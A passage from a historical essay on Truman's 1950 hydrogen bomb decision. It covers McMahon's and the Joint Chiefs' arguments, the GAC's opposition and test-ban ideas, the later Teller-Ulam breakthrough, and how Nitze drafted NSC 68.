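To see how powerful his two Supers would have to be, one needs a rule for how blast grows with yield, meaning the energy an explosion releases. The blast spreads through a volume, so the radius at which it reaches a given pressure grows as the cube root of the yield. The area grows as the square of that radius:

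area ratio = (yield ratio)^(2/3), and so yield ratio = (area ratio)^(3/2)

23^(3/2) is about 110 for the smaller Super, and 143^(3/2) is about 1,710 for the larger one. If the existing bomb had a yield of 20 kilotons (20,000 tons of TNT), the smaller Super would need a yield of about 2.2 megatons and the larger about 34 megatons. Newer American bombs were often stronger, which would raise both numbers in proportion.

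The commissioners' range of 100 to 1,000 times Hiroshima is roughly 1.5 to 15 megatons. By the same rule, bombs of that size would cover about 120 to 560 square miles. McMahon's 150 square miles was therefore reasonable for a Super as physicists then imagined it, but his 1,000 square miles would have required a bomb at least twice as powerful as the top of the AEC's range.

The rule also shows that large bombs waste energy. The larger Super would release 1,710 times as much energy as a fission bomb to destroy 143 times the area. This waste would matter little if the extra energy came from deuterium at a few cents a gram, but a great deal if the Super also needed tritium, because making each kilogram of tritium meant giving up the plutonium for about a dozen bombs. Counting one more fission bomb for the trigger, McMahon's smaller Super would destroy more area than the fission bombs given up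 for it only if it used less than about two kilograms of tritium. The larger one could use nearly twelve. Nobody knew how much tritium a Super would need, so nobody could tell whether it would increase or reduce the damage that American bombers could do.

McMahon knew of this objection. He replied that the country would not build the half-dozen new reactors quickly without a Super programme, so opponents could not count on getting the plutonium instead. He may have judged the politics well, but his reply made getting reactors built part of the case for the Super.

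He also acknowledged a shortage of targets. Moscow covered about 120 square miles and Leningrad about 110, and the opponents said that hardly any other Soviet city was large enough to need a Super. McMahon answered with a long list of other possible targets, including fleets, troops, oil fields and airfields, and argued that a Super could miss by ten miles or more and still do its job. This is true of a bomb that destroyed 1,000 square miles, because its destructive radius would be almost 18 miles. But a bomb that destroyed 150 square miles would have a radius of just under 7 miles, so a ten-mile miss would leave the aiming point outside the area of destruction. McMahon's argument combined the cost and probability of the weapon that physicists expected with some of the advantages of a much bigger one.

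His estimate of the schedule had a similar weakness. He told Truman that intensive work could succeed by early 1952, and that the AEC's own programme had envisaged a Super by about 1958. Since nobody had protested against that programme, he asked why anyone should object to doing in two years what the country had planned to do in eight. The 1958 date made a good debating point but meant little, since it lay at the far end of a long-range programme and almost nobody was working on the Super. The GAC, whose members understood the calculations better, had written that the design was too vague for "anything like a cost estimate", and thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

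Still, McMahon's letter suggests more than enthusiasm for bombs. He agreed that arms races lead to war. He wanted Truman to tell the world, at the United Nations, what a Super could do and use the horror of it to press the Soviet government into accepting international control, but Truman gave no such speech.

### The Joint Chiefs ask for less

Two days after McMahon's letter, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent a paper of about a page to Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, who forwarded it to Truman. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that Soviet possession of the weapon without American possession "would be intolerable", and that American restraint would not stop anyone else. They thought the cost was within the country's means and that military considerations "decisively outweigh" any moral objections.

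Their request was modest and, as Bundy points out, did not call for a crash programme. They thought it imperative to find out whether a thermonuclear explosion was feasible and what it would be like, and they made their remarks about military use conditional on the answer. Unlike McMahon, they wanted the whole subject kept at the highest level of secrecy.

This kind of request was much easier to defend than McMahon's, because even someone who doubted that the Super would work could agree that the country should find out. The Chiefs also did not need to know how much tritium the bomb would take.

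Strauss wrote to Truman again on 25 November, now recommending the highest priority for the Super. He put the chance of success at better than even and the time needed at perhaps two years, a year less than the minimum in the memorandum he had helped discuss. He thought a Soviet project might already be well along. He compared the choice to the naval treaties of the 1920s, in which the United States had insisted on a fleet as large as anyone's, and wrote that "a government of atheists" would not hold back on moral grounds. He also corrected the AEC commissioners' warning that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere; newer studies put the number at many hundreds.

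He also used the opponents' earlier words against them. In June 1945 a panel that included Oppenheimer had called thermonuclear reactions one of the most important subjects for study and said they might increase the energy of a bomb a thousandfold. He was right that the idea was not new, but the panel's interest in studying the reactions did not mean it wanted to build the weapon.

### Truman decides

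Truman had meanwhile given the question to a special NSC committee of Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal, the same three officials who had reviewed the plan for more atomic bombs. Truman's naval aide had suggested giving them a working staff of the calibre of Oppenheimer, the diplomat George Kennan and James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of the GAC. Instead they got departmental officials, who worked slowly and mostly defended their agencies' positions.

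The committee met only twice. Johnson and Lilienthal argued so bitterly at the first meeting that Acheson decided to deal with them separately. Acheson also talked to Oppenheimer and Conant, but could not see why American restraint would lead the Soviet government to hold back too. He thought the American public would not tolerate a delay in research on such a weapon.

The advocates' position grew stronger as the weeks passed. Almost nobody noticed for three weeks after a senator mentioned the Super on television on 1 November, but by mid-January newspaper columnists were writing about it in some detail. Truman was furious and wanted to decide before a public debate could force him to. McMahon was also hinting heavily that Congress might react badly if Truman refused. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saw Truman privately three times that month. By 19 January, according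 to Bundy, Truman had concluded that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense", and he let Acheson know that he wanted a report soon.

Acheson drafted four recommendations for the committee's second meeting, on the morning of 31 January 1950:

1. The AEC should determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, at a pace it would settle with the Department of Defense.
2. Truman should leave for later the question of producing more weapons than a test required.
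3. The State and Defense Departments should re-examine American objectives and strategy.
4. Truman should announce the work publicly, and officials should say nothing more without his approval.

Johnson objected to the second recommendation because he wanted nothing to stand in the way of production, and the others agreed to drop it. The third recommendation led to NSC 68. To Acheson's surprise, Lilienthal signed and saved his objections for the president.

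The three men went to see Truman shortly after half past twelve. Lilienthal had barely begun to explain his doubts when Truman cut him off. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard this from Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, and when everyone nodded, he said there was no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman announced that day that the AEC would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

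The advocates probably helped their cause most by getting the armed forces interested in October and November, rather than by writing the best brief. Truman had apparently made up his mind before the committee reported, and the paper he praised was the Joint Chiefs' short one, not McMahon's long one. Without the Pentagon's support, he would have faced a divided AEC, a hostile scientific committee and a senator with strong opinions, and he might have taken longer to decide. But he is unlikely to have refused for good, given how he and Acheson saw the Soviet Union by then.

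### What the decision bought

Formally, Truman had ordered a feasibility study. The main instruction, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Progress Report* (1952), was to "proceed to determine the technical" feasibility of the weapon. Truman made the full commitment in March 1950, after the special committee had sent him a second report, which appears in *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, part of Foreign Relations of the United States. By then the Joint Chiefs were asking for all-out development, and Truman gave the work the highest priority.

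News that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union influenced this second step. Fuchs had attended the 1946 conference on the Super at Los Alamos, and he signed a confession in London four days before Truman's January decision. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, think the news definitely affected the March order. Their main source is a secret history that Bethe wrote in 1952, which shows how poor Fuchs's information was.

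The classical design failed within months. Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated how much tritium it would take to ignite the deuterium and found that Teller's group had badly underestimated the amount. Bethe called the necessary amounts "spectacular" and large enough to make the weapon's economics highly questionable. Ulam and Fermi then studied whether the rest of the fuel would burn if enough tritium did ignite one end. They found that the deuterium would probably lose heat faster than fusion could replace it. They cautiously suggested that the design might do better if deuterium nuclei reacted two or three times as readily as they had assumed, but new measurements the next year showed that the nuclei reacted less readily than that.

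Bethe concluded that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong." Teller later agreed that the calculations had shown the design ideas to be wrong. His agreement matters because Bethe did not admire his conduct, so one might otherwise discount Bethe's conclusion a little.

Bethe thought the advocates could have known this before they went to Truman, because the data that Ulam and Fermi used had been available earlier. Richard Garwin, who designed the later measurements, thought physicists could have made those earlier too. The large machine calculations had to wait for better computers, but Ulam and Everett did much of their work by hand. If physicists had spent a few months on such work in 1949, Truman might have learned that the weapon McMahon was describing would probably not work.

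The idea that rescued the programme came early in 1951. Ulam had been thinking about how to make fission bombs more efficient, and proposed using the shock wave from one fission bomb to compress a separate mass of fuel. Teller suggested using the bomb's radiation instead, which would arrive before the shock wave. Compressed deuterium burns faster, so more of it can fuse before the energy escapes, and the design no longer needed large amounts of tritium. Participants have argued over the credit ever since. Meade attributes the idea of using radiation to Teller.

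Truman's order may have helped bring this about. In May 1951 Los Alamos fired a test called George, in which a very large fission bomb ignited a small quantity of deuterium and tritium. One physicist compared it to using a blast furnace to light a match. The laboratory had planned George in response to the Soviet test, and its designers, after considering two other methods, happened to choose radiation to carry the energy from the bomb to the fuel. York says that Teller and Ulam found their new design during the final calculations for George, but he also thinks that the booster programme, which predated the Soviet test, would very probably have led to the same ideas eventually. Bethe called the sequence a series of accidents, and thought that nearly any scientist who had seen only the 1950 results would have given up.

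The United States tested the new design on 1 November 1952. The device, called Mike, exploded with a force of about 10 megatons. By the rule used above, a blast of that size would cover some 400 to 450 square miles and match roughly 65 fission bombs. Mike's fuel was liquid deuterium, which engineers had to keep extremely cold, so it was an experimental device that a bomber could not carry. That month the AEC also tested King, a pure fission bomb of 500 kilotons, which Bethe had first proposed as a substitute for the Super. King would have covered about 60 square miles, or half of Moscow. A hydrogen bomb suitable for aircraft followed in 1954.

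McMahon's forecast of early 1952 was off by less than a year, and the AEC's minimum of three years was slightly too long. He was less accurate in warning that Stalin might have a Super within three years or even sooner. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion fuel in August 1953, but it was probably smaller than King, and the first Soviet multi-megaton test came in November 1955. Calling McMahon's date for the American bomb a good forecast would be generous, because the country built a different weapon from the one he expected, and nobody had thought of it when he wrote.

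The Super was still not a ready proposal on the day Truman approved it. Its advocates now had a cost estimate but no workable design, and the main technical objection turned out to be right. Since August, they had gained the fourth condition, a sponsor with access. Strauss, McMahon and the Joint Chiefs could reach Truman by at least three routes. This was enough because the January request was only to find out whether the weapon could work, which took very little preparation to propose. By the time Ulam and Fermi concluded that the design would not work, the project already had the highest priority, and nobody had to persuade Truman again to support a different design.

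## What the opponents of the hydrogen bomb offered instead

The Super's main opponents were the eight GAC members who met in Washington from 28 to 30 October 1949. Most of the programme they offered concerned fission bombs, and they settled their position on the Super over a single weekend. On Saturday they still disagreed widely. Lilienthal's diary, which Galison and Bernstein quote, records that Conant was flatly against the weapon, Fermi thought the country had to explore it and could decide later about using it, and Rabi expected the government to go ahead anyway. Nine days before the committee reported, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the Super. By Sunday all eight opposed a high-priority programme, and several participants later gave Conant most of the credit.

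These proposals came two months after the Soviet test, so they fail the first condition of readiness. This did not put the opponents at a particular disadvantage, because Strauss's and Lawrence's plans were also only weeks old.

### The committee's report

In the first part of its report, the General Advisory Committee asked the AEC to find out quickly how much more fissile material it could make by using low-grade ores and building more separation plants and reactors. It also asked the AEC to estimate the cost of expensive projects instead of dismissing them. The members wanted more work on tactical weapons, atomic bombs for use against armies rather than cities, and they strongly favoured the booster if the 1951 tests went well. The reactors they proposed for producing spare neutrons could make tritium for boosters, but the majority wanted the AEC's contractors to understand that the reactors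 were not a step towards the Super.

The second part explained why no member would endorse a high-priority Super programme. Only a full test would show whether a given design worked, and it might take many tests to establish that no design would. The members still thought an imaginative effort would probably succeed within five years. Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical problems to get his way on the moral question. York answers in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the forecast could hardly have been more favourable given what anyone knew in 1949. It was too optimistic about the design the committee was considering, which failed within months. The forecast also weakened the opponents' case, because if the Super would probably work, Soviet physicists could probably build one too.

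All eight members hoped that nobody would develop the weapon, and they thought an all-out American effort would be wrong "at the present moment". They wanted the government to declassify enough information for the president to explain the matter to the public. They disagreed about how firmly the United States should commit itself to not developing the weapon.

Six of the opponents, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They argued that its only real use was to destroy very large areas and kill the civilians in them, so that it "might become a weapon of genocide", and that owning it would damage the country's reputation. In response to the Soviet danger, they argued that American restraint could set an example and put some limit on war, and that if the Soviet Union built and used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate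 about as effectively with its many atomic bombs.

Acheson and McMahon both attacked the first answer. According to Bundy in The New York Review of Books, neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for expecting Stalin to follow an American example. The second answer was much better because it did not depend on Soviet goodwill.

Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech and one of the six, tried to quantify the military argument in December. He assumed that a Super would release 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb and destroy about 100 times the area, but thought that 30 atomic bombs could do the same job on any realistic target. He estimated that each Super would take the resources of eight atomic bombs, four for its fissile material and four for the reactor time spent on tritium. By that count, the Super would destroy almost four times as much area for the same resources,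 which he reduced to two or three times after allowing for other expenses. DuBridge did not think this was enough to justify it.

So even an opponent's figures favoured the Super, measured by the plutonium given up to make it. But those figures probably allowed for too little tritium. If making a kilogram of tritium meant giving up the plutonium for about a dozen bombs, giving up four bombs would yield only about a third of a kilogram. The calculations of 1950 showed that the classical design needed far more tritium than its supporters had assumed.

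### The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed

Fermi and Rabi wrote separately and in harsher moral language than the majority, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They estimated that it would destroy between 150 and about 1,000 square miles, or more. But they also proposed that the president invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge not to proceed" with such weapons. They wrote that even without inspectors, the United States would very probably detect the test another country would need to finish one.

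The opponents' means of verification rested on two points that the Super's advocates largely accepted: nobody could rely on a Super without exploding one, and such an explosion would be hard to hide. All five AEC commissioners, including Strauss, believed that the United States would detect a first Soviet test. They told Truman so on 9 November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, a memorandum that Lilienthal (1949) sent on their behalf. American aircraft had just detected a much smaller Soviet explosion, and they were flying largely because Strauss had insisted on it in 1947. Although he wanted the Super, he had helped create a system that could have policed a ban on it.

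The proposal was only a few sentences long, and Fermi and Rabi left important things out. They did not say what the United States should do if the Soviet government refused to sign. In the joint part of the report, Oppenheimer described their renunciation as conditional on the Soviet response, which implies that a refusal would free the United States to build the Super. They also did not define "weapons of this category". The committee wanted to test a booster in 1951, and a booster also burns deuterium and tritium, so a treaty would have had to distinguish boosters from the Super, perhaps by limiting the size of the explosion. And they did not say whether theoretical work could continue. Bundy thinks that one more discussion could have turned the idea into a thermonuclear test ban while research continued. He seems a little optimistic about the drafting, but he found no record of anyone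 asking Fermi or Rabi to elaborate.

### McMahon's objections

McMahon thought the committee's report "suicidal". In the parts of his letter that Galison and Bernstein quote, he told Truman he saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones doing the same damage. He compared Hiroshima with the wartime fire raids on Hamburg and Tokyo, which by his figures had killed more people. He would give up the Super only in exchange for a "just and enforceable" system of control, and he thought "disarmament by example" smacked of appeasement. Karl Compton, a physicist who chaired the Defense Department's research board, wrote to Truman on 9 November that the Soviet government could not be trusted and that abstaining without inspection would be foolish.

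DuBridge had a fair reply on morality. He wrote that a great step forward in weapons of terror would make the country's moral position worse, and that one could see this without thinking that atomic bombs were moral and the Super immoral.

McMahon's charge of disarming by example was a good objection to the majority, but it mostly misses Fermi and Rabi, whose pledge would have bound both sides. Compton's objection does apply to them, and there are several things to say in reply:

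- A Soviet government that cheated would have to choose between a bomb it had never tested and a test that the United States would probably detect.
- The United States would still have its atomic bombs, so a breach would not leave it defenceless.
- The AEC commissioners thought the United States might be more vulnerable to a Super than the Soviet Union, because a ship could carry a bomb too large for any aircraft. A ban that both sides kept might therefore have favoured the United States.

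York also estimated how far behind the United States would have been if it had held back and the Soviet Union had not. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union tests a multi-megaton bomb in November 1955, as it did, and the United States begins a crash programme only after the smaller Soviet test of August 1953. He thinks that, with better computers and several years of booster research, the Americans would have had their own bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would have mattered little, because building a large number of weapons takes much longer. He thinks the Soviet bomb would more likely have come years later without the American test of 1952 to spur it on.

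York was writing with knowledge of how the Soviet programme had turned out, which nobody had in 1949. The commissioners told Truman that Soviet scientists could probably develop a Super about as fast as Americans could. By the time American aircraft picked up debris from a Soviet test, the Soviet Union would already have had a working design. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks that any president who had held back and then seen a Soviet success would have suffered severe political damage. That objection is harder to answer, though it is stronger against unilateral renunciation than against a pledge that Moscow had publicly broken.

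### The commissioners and George Kennan

Lilienthal agreed with most of what the GAC majority wrote, but his own statement to Truman was mainly about the country's reliance on atomic weapons. He thought Americans already saw the stockpile as a cheap and easy answer to their security problems, and that the Super would start "another costly cycle of misconception and illusion". He wanted Truman to announce that the weapon did not fit the country's programme for peace, but he suggested no new terms to offer Moscow.

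Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, went further. He thought the Soviet bomb had made the existing American plan for international control obsolete, and he wanted the United States to open new negotiations by deciding not to build the hydrogen bomb. That decision would be a gesture of good faith and would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He asked for an early review if negotiations failed, rather than tying the decision to any particular Soviet act.

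Gordon Dean set out the secret approach that he and Strauss favoured. The United States would privately tell the Soviet government that a thermonuclear weapon was possible, that it did not want to develop one, and that the two countries should start at once on controls for all weapons of mass destruction. If Moscow refused, the United States would publish an account of its efforts and, if the armed forces agreed, build the weapon. Of all the proposals, this was the clearest about what the United States would do after a refusal. Its weakness was that it sought "satisfactory international controls" on all weapons of mass destruction, over which the two governments had been deadlocked for three years.

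Dean and Strauss's approach could have been combined with Fermi and Rabi's pledge in a private offer to ban only the Super, with test detection to check compliance and an American programme to follow if Moscow said no. This would have been a much more usable proposal than either was alone. Strauss might not have supported it, and by 25 November he was asking for the bomb to be given the highest priority. Nobody seems to have tried to combine the two ideas, and neither government ever raised the subject with the other.

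George Kennan, who was about to leave his post as head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, worked on the broadest alternative. His staff was already studying international control in October, and he finished a long paper on 20 January 1950, a day after Truman had made his leanings clear to Acheson. Kennan questioned whether the United States should plan to use atomic weapons first in a war. He did not know how many bombs the country had or how powerful they were, and according to Bundy he never asked.

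John Hickerson, the assistant secretary for United Nations affairs, criticised a draft of Kennan's paper. Hickerson (1950), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs*, described Kennan's main proposal as a temporary ban based on a "suppression formula" that Arthur Squires and Cuthbert Daniel had published in 1947. The formula roughly meant shutting down dangerous atomic plants for the time being, rather than having an international body run them. It is the only part of these new proposals that was written before the Soviet test.

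Hickerson thought that the inspection provisions had gaps and that Moscow would dislike them as much as the existing ones. He also objected that the United States would give up its chief offensive weapon while the Soviet Union kept its army, and he wanted to hear from the Joint Chiefs before changing anything. Kennan had no time to answer, because Truman decided a week after Hickerson sent his comments to Acheson's office.

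### The deadlocked plan and the effect of secrecy

The United States already had an official proposal for restraint, a 1946 plan for an international authority with powers over atomic energy in every country, including the Soviet Union. Conant, who helped draft it, had wanted something "as nearly as possible rascal proof". The United Nations had adopted a version of the plan. By Hickerson's count, 40 countries approved the plan in 1948 and 49 voted to reaffirm its principles in November 1949. The Soviet government rejected the plan and in January 1950 began a boycott that ended the closed talks among the main powers.

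By most measures in the readiness test, this was the best-prepared plan of all. It predated the Soviet bomb, experts had worked through it in detail, and it was official policy. But it needed Stalin's agreement, and nobody had a way to persuade him. The plan also made it harder to propose anything simpler. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that autumn that any less binding scheme would cause too much argument inside the government to win approval in time. Officials who suggested a pledge without inspectors would have been dropping the demand that 49 countries had just endorsed. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had all helped create the original proposal, and Bundy thinks the Soviet rejections had left each of them wary of looking soft on inspection.

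Secrecy then kept out people who might have helped the opponents. The GAC members accepted an order to say nothing about their report and went home, which Rabi later regretted. In November Truman barred officials and scientific advisers from discussing the subject publicly. The advocates had to keep the same secrets, but they had McMahon, who had a staff, a committee with clearances and access to the president. The opponents' likely supporters, such as the churches that Conant expected to approve of a firm stand, did not know there was anything to support, and Bundy writes that there was "no lobby at all for a test ban."

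A poll taken around the time of Truman's announcement suggests that the opponents missed potential public support for negotiating first. Respondents favoured building the bomb by 73 percent to 18, but about half wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union before doing so. Some opponents also wanted to keep the debate secret, including Bethe, who feared that a public argument would push the Soviet government into a race.

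Friendly governments also had little part in the debate, although a worldwide pledge would have needed them. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Fifth Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949), Karl Compton told Kennan's staff that the United States should work more closely with Britain and Canada, and that British scientists could be especially useful in detecting Soviet activity. Hickerson agreed with Kennan that Britain, Canada and France should know what Washington was doing. But a 1946 American law had cut off most sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain.

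The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Text | Verification | Sponsor near Truman | Answer to a Soviet refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAC majority's renunciation | About a page of reasons | None, since it bound only the United States | Lilienthal | Rely on atomic bombs |
| Fermi and Rabi's pledge | A few sentences | Detection of tests | None | Implied freedom to build the Super |
| Smyth's new negotiations | A short statement | Left open | Smyth, through the AEC | Early review of the decision |
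| Dean and Strauss's secret approach | An outline | "Satisfactory" controls, not specified | Strauss, through Souers | Build the Super |
| Kennan's temporary ban | A long paper | Inspection, with gaps in Hickerson's view | None in time | Hickerson expected a refusal |

None of these was ready. Lilienthal was tired and wanted to leave government, though his seat on Truman's committee of three made him look like a strong sponsor. The day after the GAC finished, Oppenheimer was already worrying about whether he had the stamina for the fight. By 27 January, Smyth was hinting that he might support the Super, and Sumner Pike, the third commissioner who had opposed it, said he did not know what his views were.

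### What became of the fission programme

The opponents did have a plan. The government carried out much of the first part of the GAC's report. It greatly increased the production of fissile material, built reactors that could supply spare neutrons, and tested the booster in 1951. In 1952 it also tested King, Bethe's very large fission bomb.

The GAC deserves only part of the credit, because other people had prepared these plans, which were ready or nearly ready. Truman had approved a large expansion of production eleven days before the committee reported, and the AEC had scheduled the booster before the Soviet test. By York's account, the committee mostly endorsed what the AEC's division heads had already proposed.

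They also gave Truman no reason to refuse the Super, because he could accept all of them and still build it. King, for example, began as a substitute for the Super and ended up as a backup for it. Only a renunciation or a pledge would have made him choose, and the opponents had developed those parts least.

### The 1952 proposal to postpone the first test

The idea of a test ban came back in the spring of 1952, when Acheson appointed a panel, chaired by Oppenheimer, to advise him on disarmament. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. McGeorge Bundy became its secretary, so his later essay on the missed test ban is partly a defence of an idea his own panel had promoted.

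On 6 May, two years after Truman's decision, Bush suggested telling the Soviet government that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if it promised not to test one either. The United States could then tell whether Moscow kept its word without inspecting Soviet territory. Bush offered the proposal only as an illustration, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). John Ferguson of the Policy Planning Staff objected that it would undercut the official American position that disclosure and verification had to come first.

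The panel did more work on verification than anyone had in 1949. *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (Bundy, 1952) enclosed minutes of a June meeting at which two technical experts discussed a wider disarmament agreement. They thought that a few hundred observers could rule out any major secret buildup if they could go anywhere after showing cause, inspect declared arms plants at any time, and require supervisors to answer questions. Such a system might miss a few hidden bombs, but by 1952 a few bombs would no longer decide a war. The panel's guests disagreed about whether American restraint would slow the Soviet programme. A specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason to delay, because Moscow would go ahead anyway. A scientist thought that American success would greatly stimulate Soviet work, and that without it the Soviet Union might not proceed.

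By early September the panel had a written report on the timing of the test. It argued that a successful explosion would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible, that the debris might give them clues to the design, and that hydrogen bombs on both sides would hurt the United States and its allies more than the Soviet Union, which had fewer large targets. It added that the American lead in atomic bombs made it safe to wait. Nitze replied that the Soviet government would use a ban to catch up and then break it, and that detection from outside the country might not always work.

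This proposal had a text, a means of verification, some answer to Soviet cheating and a sponsor who could see the Secretary of State. It was closer to ready than anything the opponents had produced in 1949. But the weapon now had a workable design, and the AEC had set the test for 1 November. Most of the panel's natural allies had left the government or changed their minds. According to a note of Dulles's talk with Acheson (Truman Library, 1952), the members were unsure whether to submit a report at all, because they feared that it would reach the Alsop brothers, the columnists who had infuriated Truman in 1950.

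Acheson and Robert Lovett, the new Secretary of Defense, dismissed the idea at an NSC meeting in October, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers on it. Truman never saw the proposal. He did consider a much shorter delay of about two weeks to keep the test away from the presidential election on 4 November. He would not order it himself but let it be known that he would accept a technical reason for waiting. An AEC commissioner flew to the Pacific to look for one, but the weather favoured going ahead, and the test took place on schedule.

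## NSC 68 and the Committee on the Present Danger, 1950 to 1952

On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered the AEC to find out whether the Super could work. He also ordered the State and Defense Departments to re-examine American aims and strategy "in the light of the probable fission bomb capability" of the Soviet Union. The second order is less well known but led to far more spending. Paul Nitze, who had just taken over the Policy Planning Staff from Kennan, ran the review and oversaw the writing of NSC 68.

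### How Nitze got the assignment

Nitze helped write the order. In *Paul H. Nitze Oral History Interviews, August 5 and August 6, 1975* (McKinzie, 1990), he said Lilienthal's main objection to the Super was that nobody had thought through a strategy for a world with such weapons. To meet that objection, Nitze called for a review of strategy in the last paragraph of the paper he drafted for Acheson. Lilienthal wanted the country to rely less on atomic weapons, but by pressing his objection he helped give the job of rethinking strategy to Nitze, who wanted to spend much more on nearly every kind of defence.

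*NSC-68*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes two recommendations that Nitze had made earlier without success. He had asked for more money to build up the defences of regional powers, and he had wanted the government to plan for the whole world, whereas Kennan concentrated on five centres of power. His staff work on the hydrogen bomb had gone well and Acheson trusted him, so he put both ideas into NSC 68. This is close to Kingdon's description of people who have a solution and wait for a problem, except that Nitze had opinions but not yet a programme.

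Major General Truman Landon of the Air Force, who represented the Joint Chiefs, first brought a modest list of what the Chiefs hoped to get from the review, such as a few more air wings and divisions. After a week or two he realised that Nitze meant to rethink the whole strategy, and he joined in enthusiastically. Nitze called this "a revolt from within" the Pentagon. The revolt was against Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, who had promised Truman that he would hold defence spending to about $12.5 billion or $13 billion a year.

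The group wrote quickly, from February to early April, but showed its drafts to outsiders. Oppenheimer spent an hour reading eight sections on 27 February. According to the Office of the Historian's *Record of the Meeting of the State–Defense Policy Review Group* (1950), he then asked Nitze whether the group had concluded that there was "no honest escape from an increased effort". Henry Smyth of the AEC read the drafts in March, and Nitze also consulted Conant and Lawrence. So three opponents of the Super saw the plan before Nitze's staff finished it. Some of the consultants worried that an American buildup would look threatening in Moscow and leave both countries less safe. Nitze heard them out but does not seem to have changed his conclusions.

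Rearden (2012) summarises NSC 68 in *Council of War*, an official history of the Joint Chiefs. NSC 68 held that the Soviet government wanted to dominate the world and was putting up to 40 percent of national output into military power and the industries behind it. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have enough atomic bombs by mid-1954 to do serious damage to the United States, and called 1954 the "year of maximum danger". It recommended a rapid buildup of the political, economic and military strength of the United States and its allies, including enough ground, air and sea forces to make the country less dependent on atomic weapons, which was roughly what Lilienthal had asked for.

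### The meeting with Louis Johnson

The report was supposed to come from Johnson as well as Acheson, so on 22 March Nitze and Acheson held a briefing for Johnson at the State Department. According to the minutes, Johnson said that neither he nor General Bradley had read the draft, cut Nitze off, and said he did not want to hear the conclusions. Acheson reminded him that they would both have to sign the report. Johnson walked out. Nitze recalled that Johnson called the whole effort a conspiracy between Nitze and Landon to break his budget ceiling, and that General James Burns, Johnson's representative in the group, stayed behind and wept at Nitze's desk.

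In 1975 Nitze said he had wanted the briefing because Johnson should know about the work. But according to *NSC-68*, Nitze restricted the draft's circulation mainly to keep it from Johnson, worked with the services to isolate him, and wrote out for Acheson that day how the meeting should go. Johnson behaved badly, but he was right that his subordinates were working around him.

After that, Nitze built support among Johnson's subordinates. The Joint Chiefs endorsed the paper first, followed by the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force. It then went to Johnson, who would have been alone in dissenting, and he signed it.

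### A plan without a price

NSC 68 contained no estimate of what the buildup would cost, though Nitze had one in mind. At a seminar with Acheson in 1953, after both had left office, he said the group had been thinking of spending about $50 billion a year for several years, or four times Johnson's ceiling. He added that if the paper had included such a figure, "we never would have gotten the concurrences".

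By 1975 Nitze remembered the number as about $40 billion, part of it for economic programmes, and gave a more respectable reason for leaving it out. He said that proper costing takes hundreds of people and that the group could not do it in the time available. Both reasons may be true, but the first is easier to believe because it does him less credit and he gave it much sooner. Rearden puts the private estimates at $35 billion to $50 billion a year and agrees that NSC 68 left them out on purpose to avoid frightening Truman. Rearden isn't a wholly independent judge, since he had earlier helped Nitze write a memoir, published in 1989. Acheson knew roughly what the programme would cost, but Rearden found no evidence that he told Truman.

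NSC 68 also left out how the services would share the money, because that would have started a fight inside the Pentagon. These omissions were deliberate, and because of them NSC 68 fails the second condition of readiness. Nitze judged that he could not get both a cost estimate and a full set of signatures, and he chose the signatures.

He also kept the formal request small. As Nitze told McKinzie, Truman only had to reaffirm NSC 20/4, a paper on policy towards the Soviet Union that he had already approved. The Joint Chiefs had done something similar with the Super, asking Truman only to find out whether it would work.

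This time Nitze made little progress. Truman received NSC 68 on 7 April and referred it to the NSC, saying that he would approve no new spending without detailed justification. A committee of economic experts thought the country could afford the programme if the government took some precautions. The Bureau of the Budget disagreed, and Truman sided with the Bureau. On 23 May he told his budget director to keep raising questions, and said that the programme was not as large as some people seemed to think. The Bureau tentatively planned increases of $1 billion to $3 billion a year, whereas Nitze's figure of $50 billion would have meant an increase of about $37 billion.

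Meanwhile, Johnson told the services that the existing ceilings still applied. In an interview that Nitze dated to June, Truman told the columnist Arthur Krock that he still meant to hold the defence budget down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* describes the report at this stage as apparently about to be discarded. Nitze later said that Truman had approved the report's conclusions in April, but he seems to have meant only the part that repeated NSC 20/4.

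### Korea, and then China

North Korean troops invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Nitze was salmon fishing in New Brunswick, and by the time he got back to Washington, Truman had already committed air and naval forces. Nitze doubted the decision because he thought the United States lacked the forces to fight there. He had just spent two months writing that American forces were too small, and the war was now evidence for that argument.

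Nitze had also heard a prediction of the attack. He recalled that the economist Alexander Sachs came to see him that spring with papers arguing that Soviet leaders would want to exploit their recent gains. Sachs thought they would most likely do so through a North Korean attack in about the summer of 1950. Nitze found this fairly persuasive and discussed it with the American ambassador to South Korea, who was trying to get $10 million in military aid. However, NSC 68 was not based on that forecast and contained no plan for a war in Korea.

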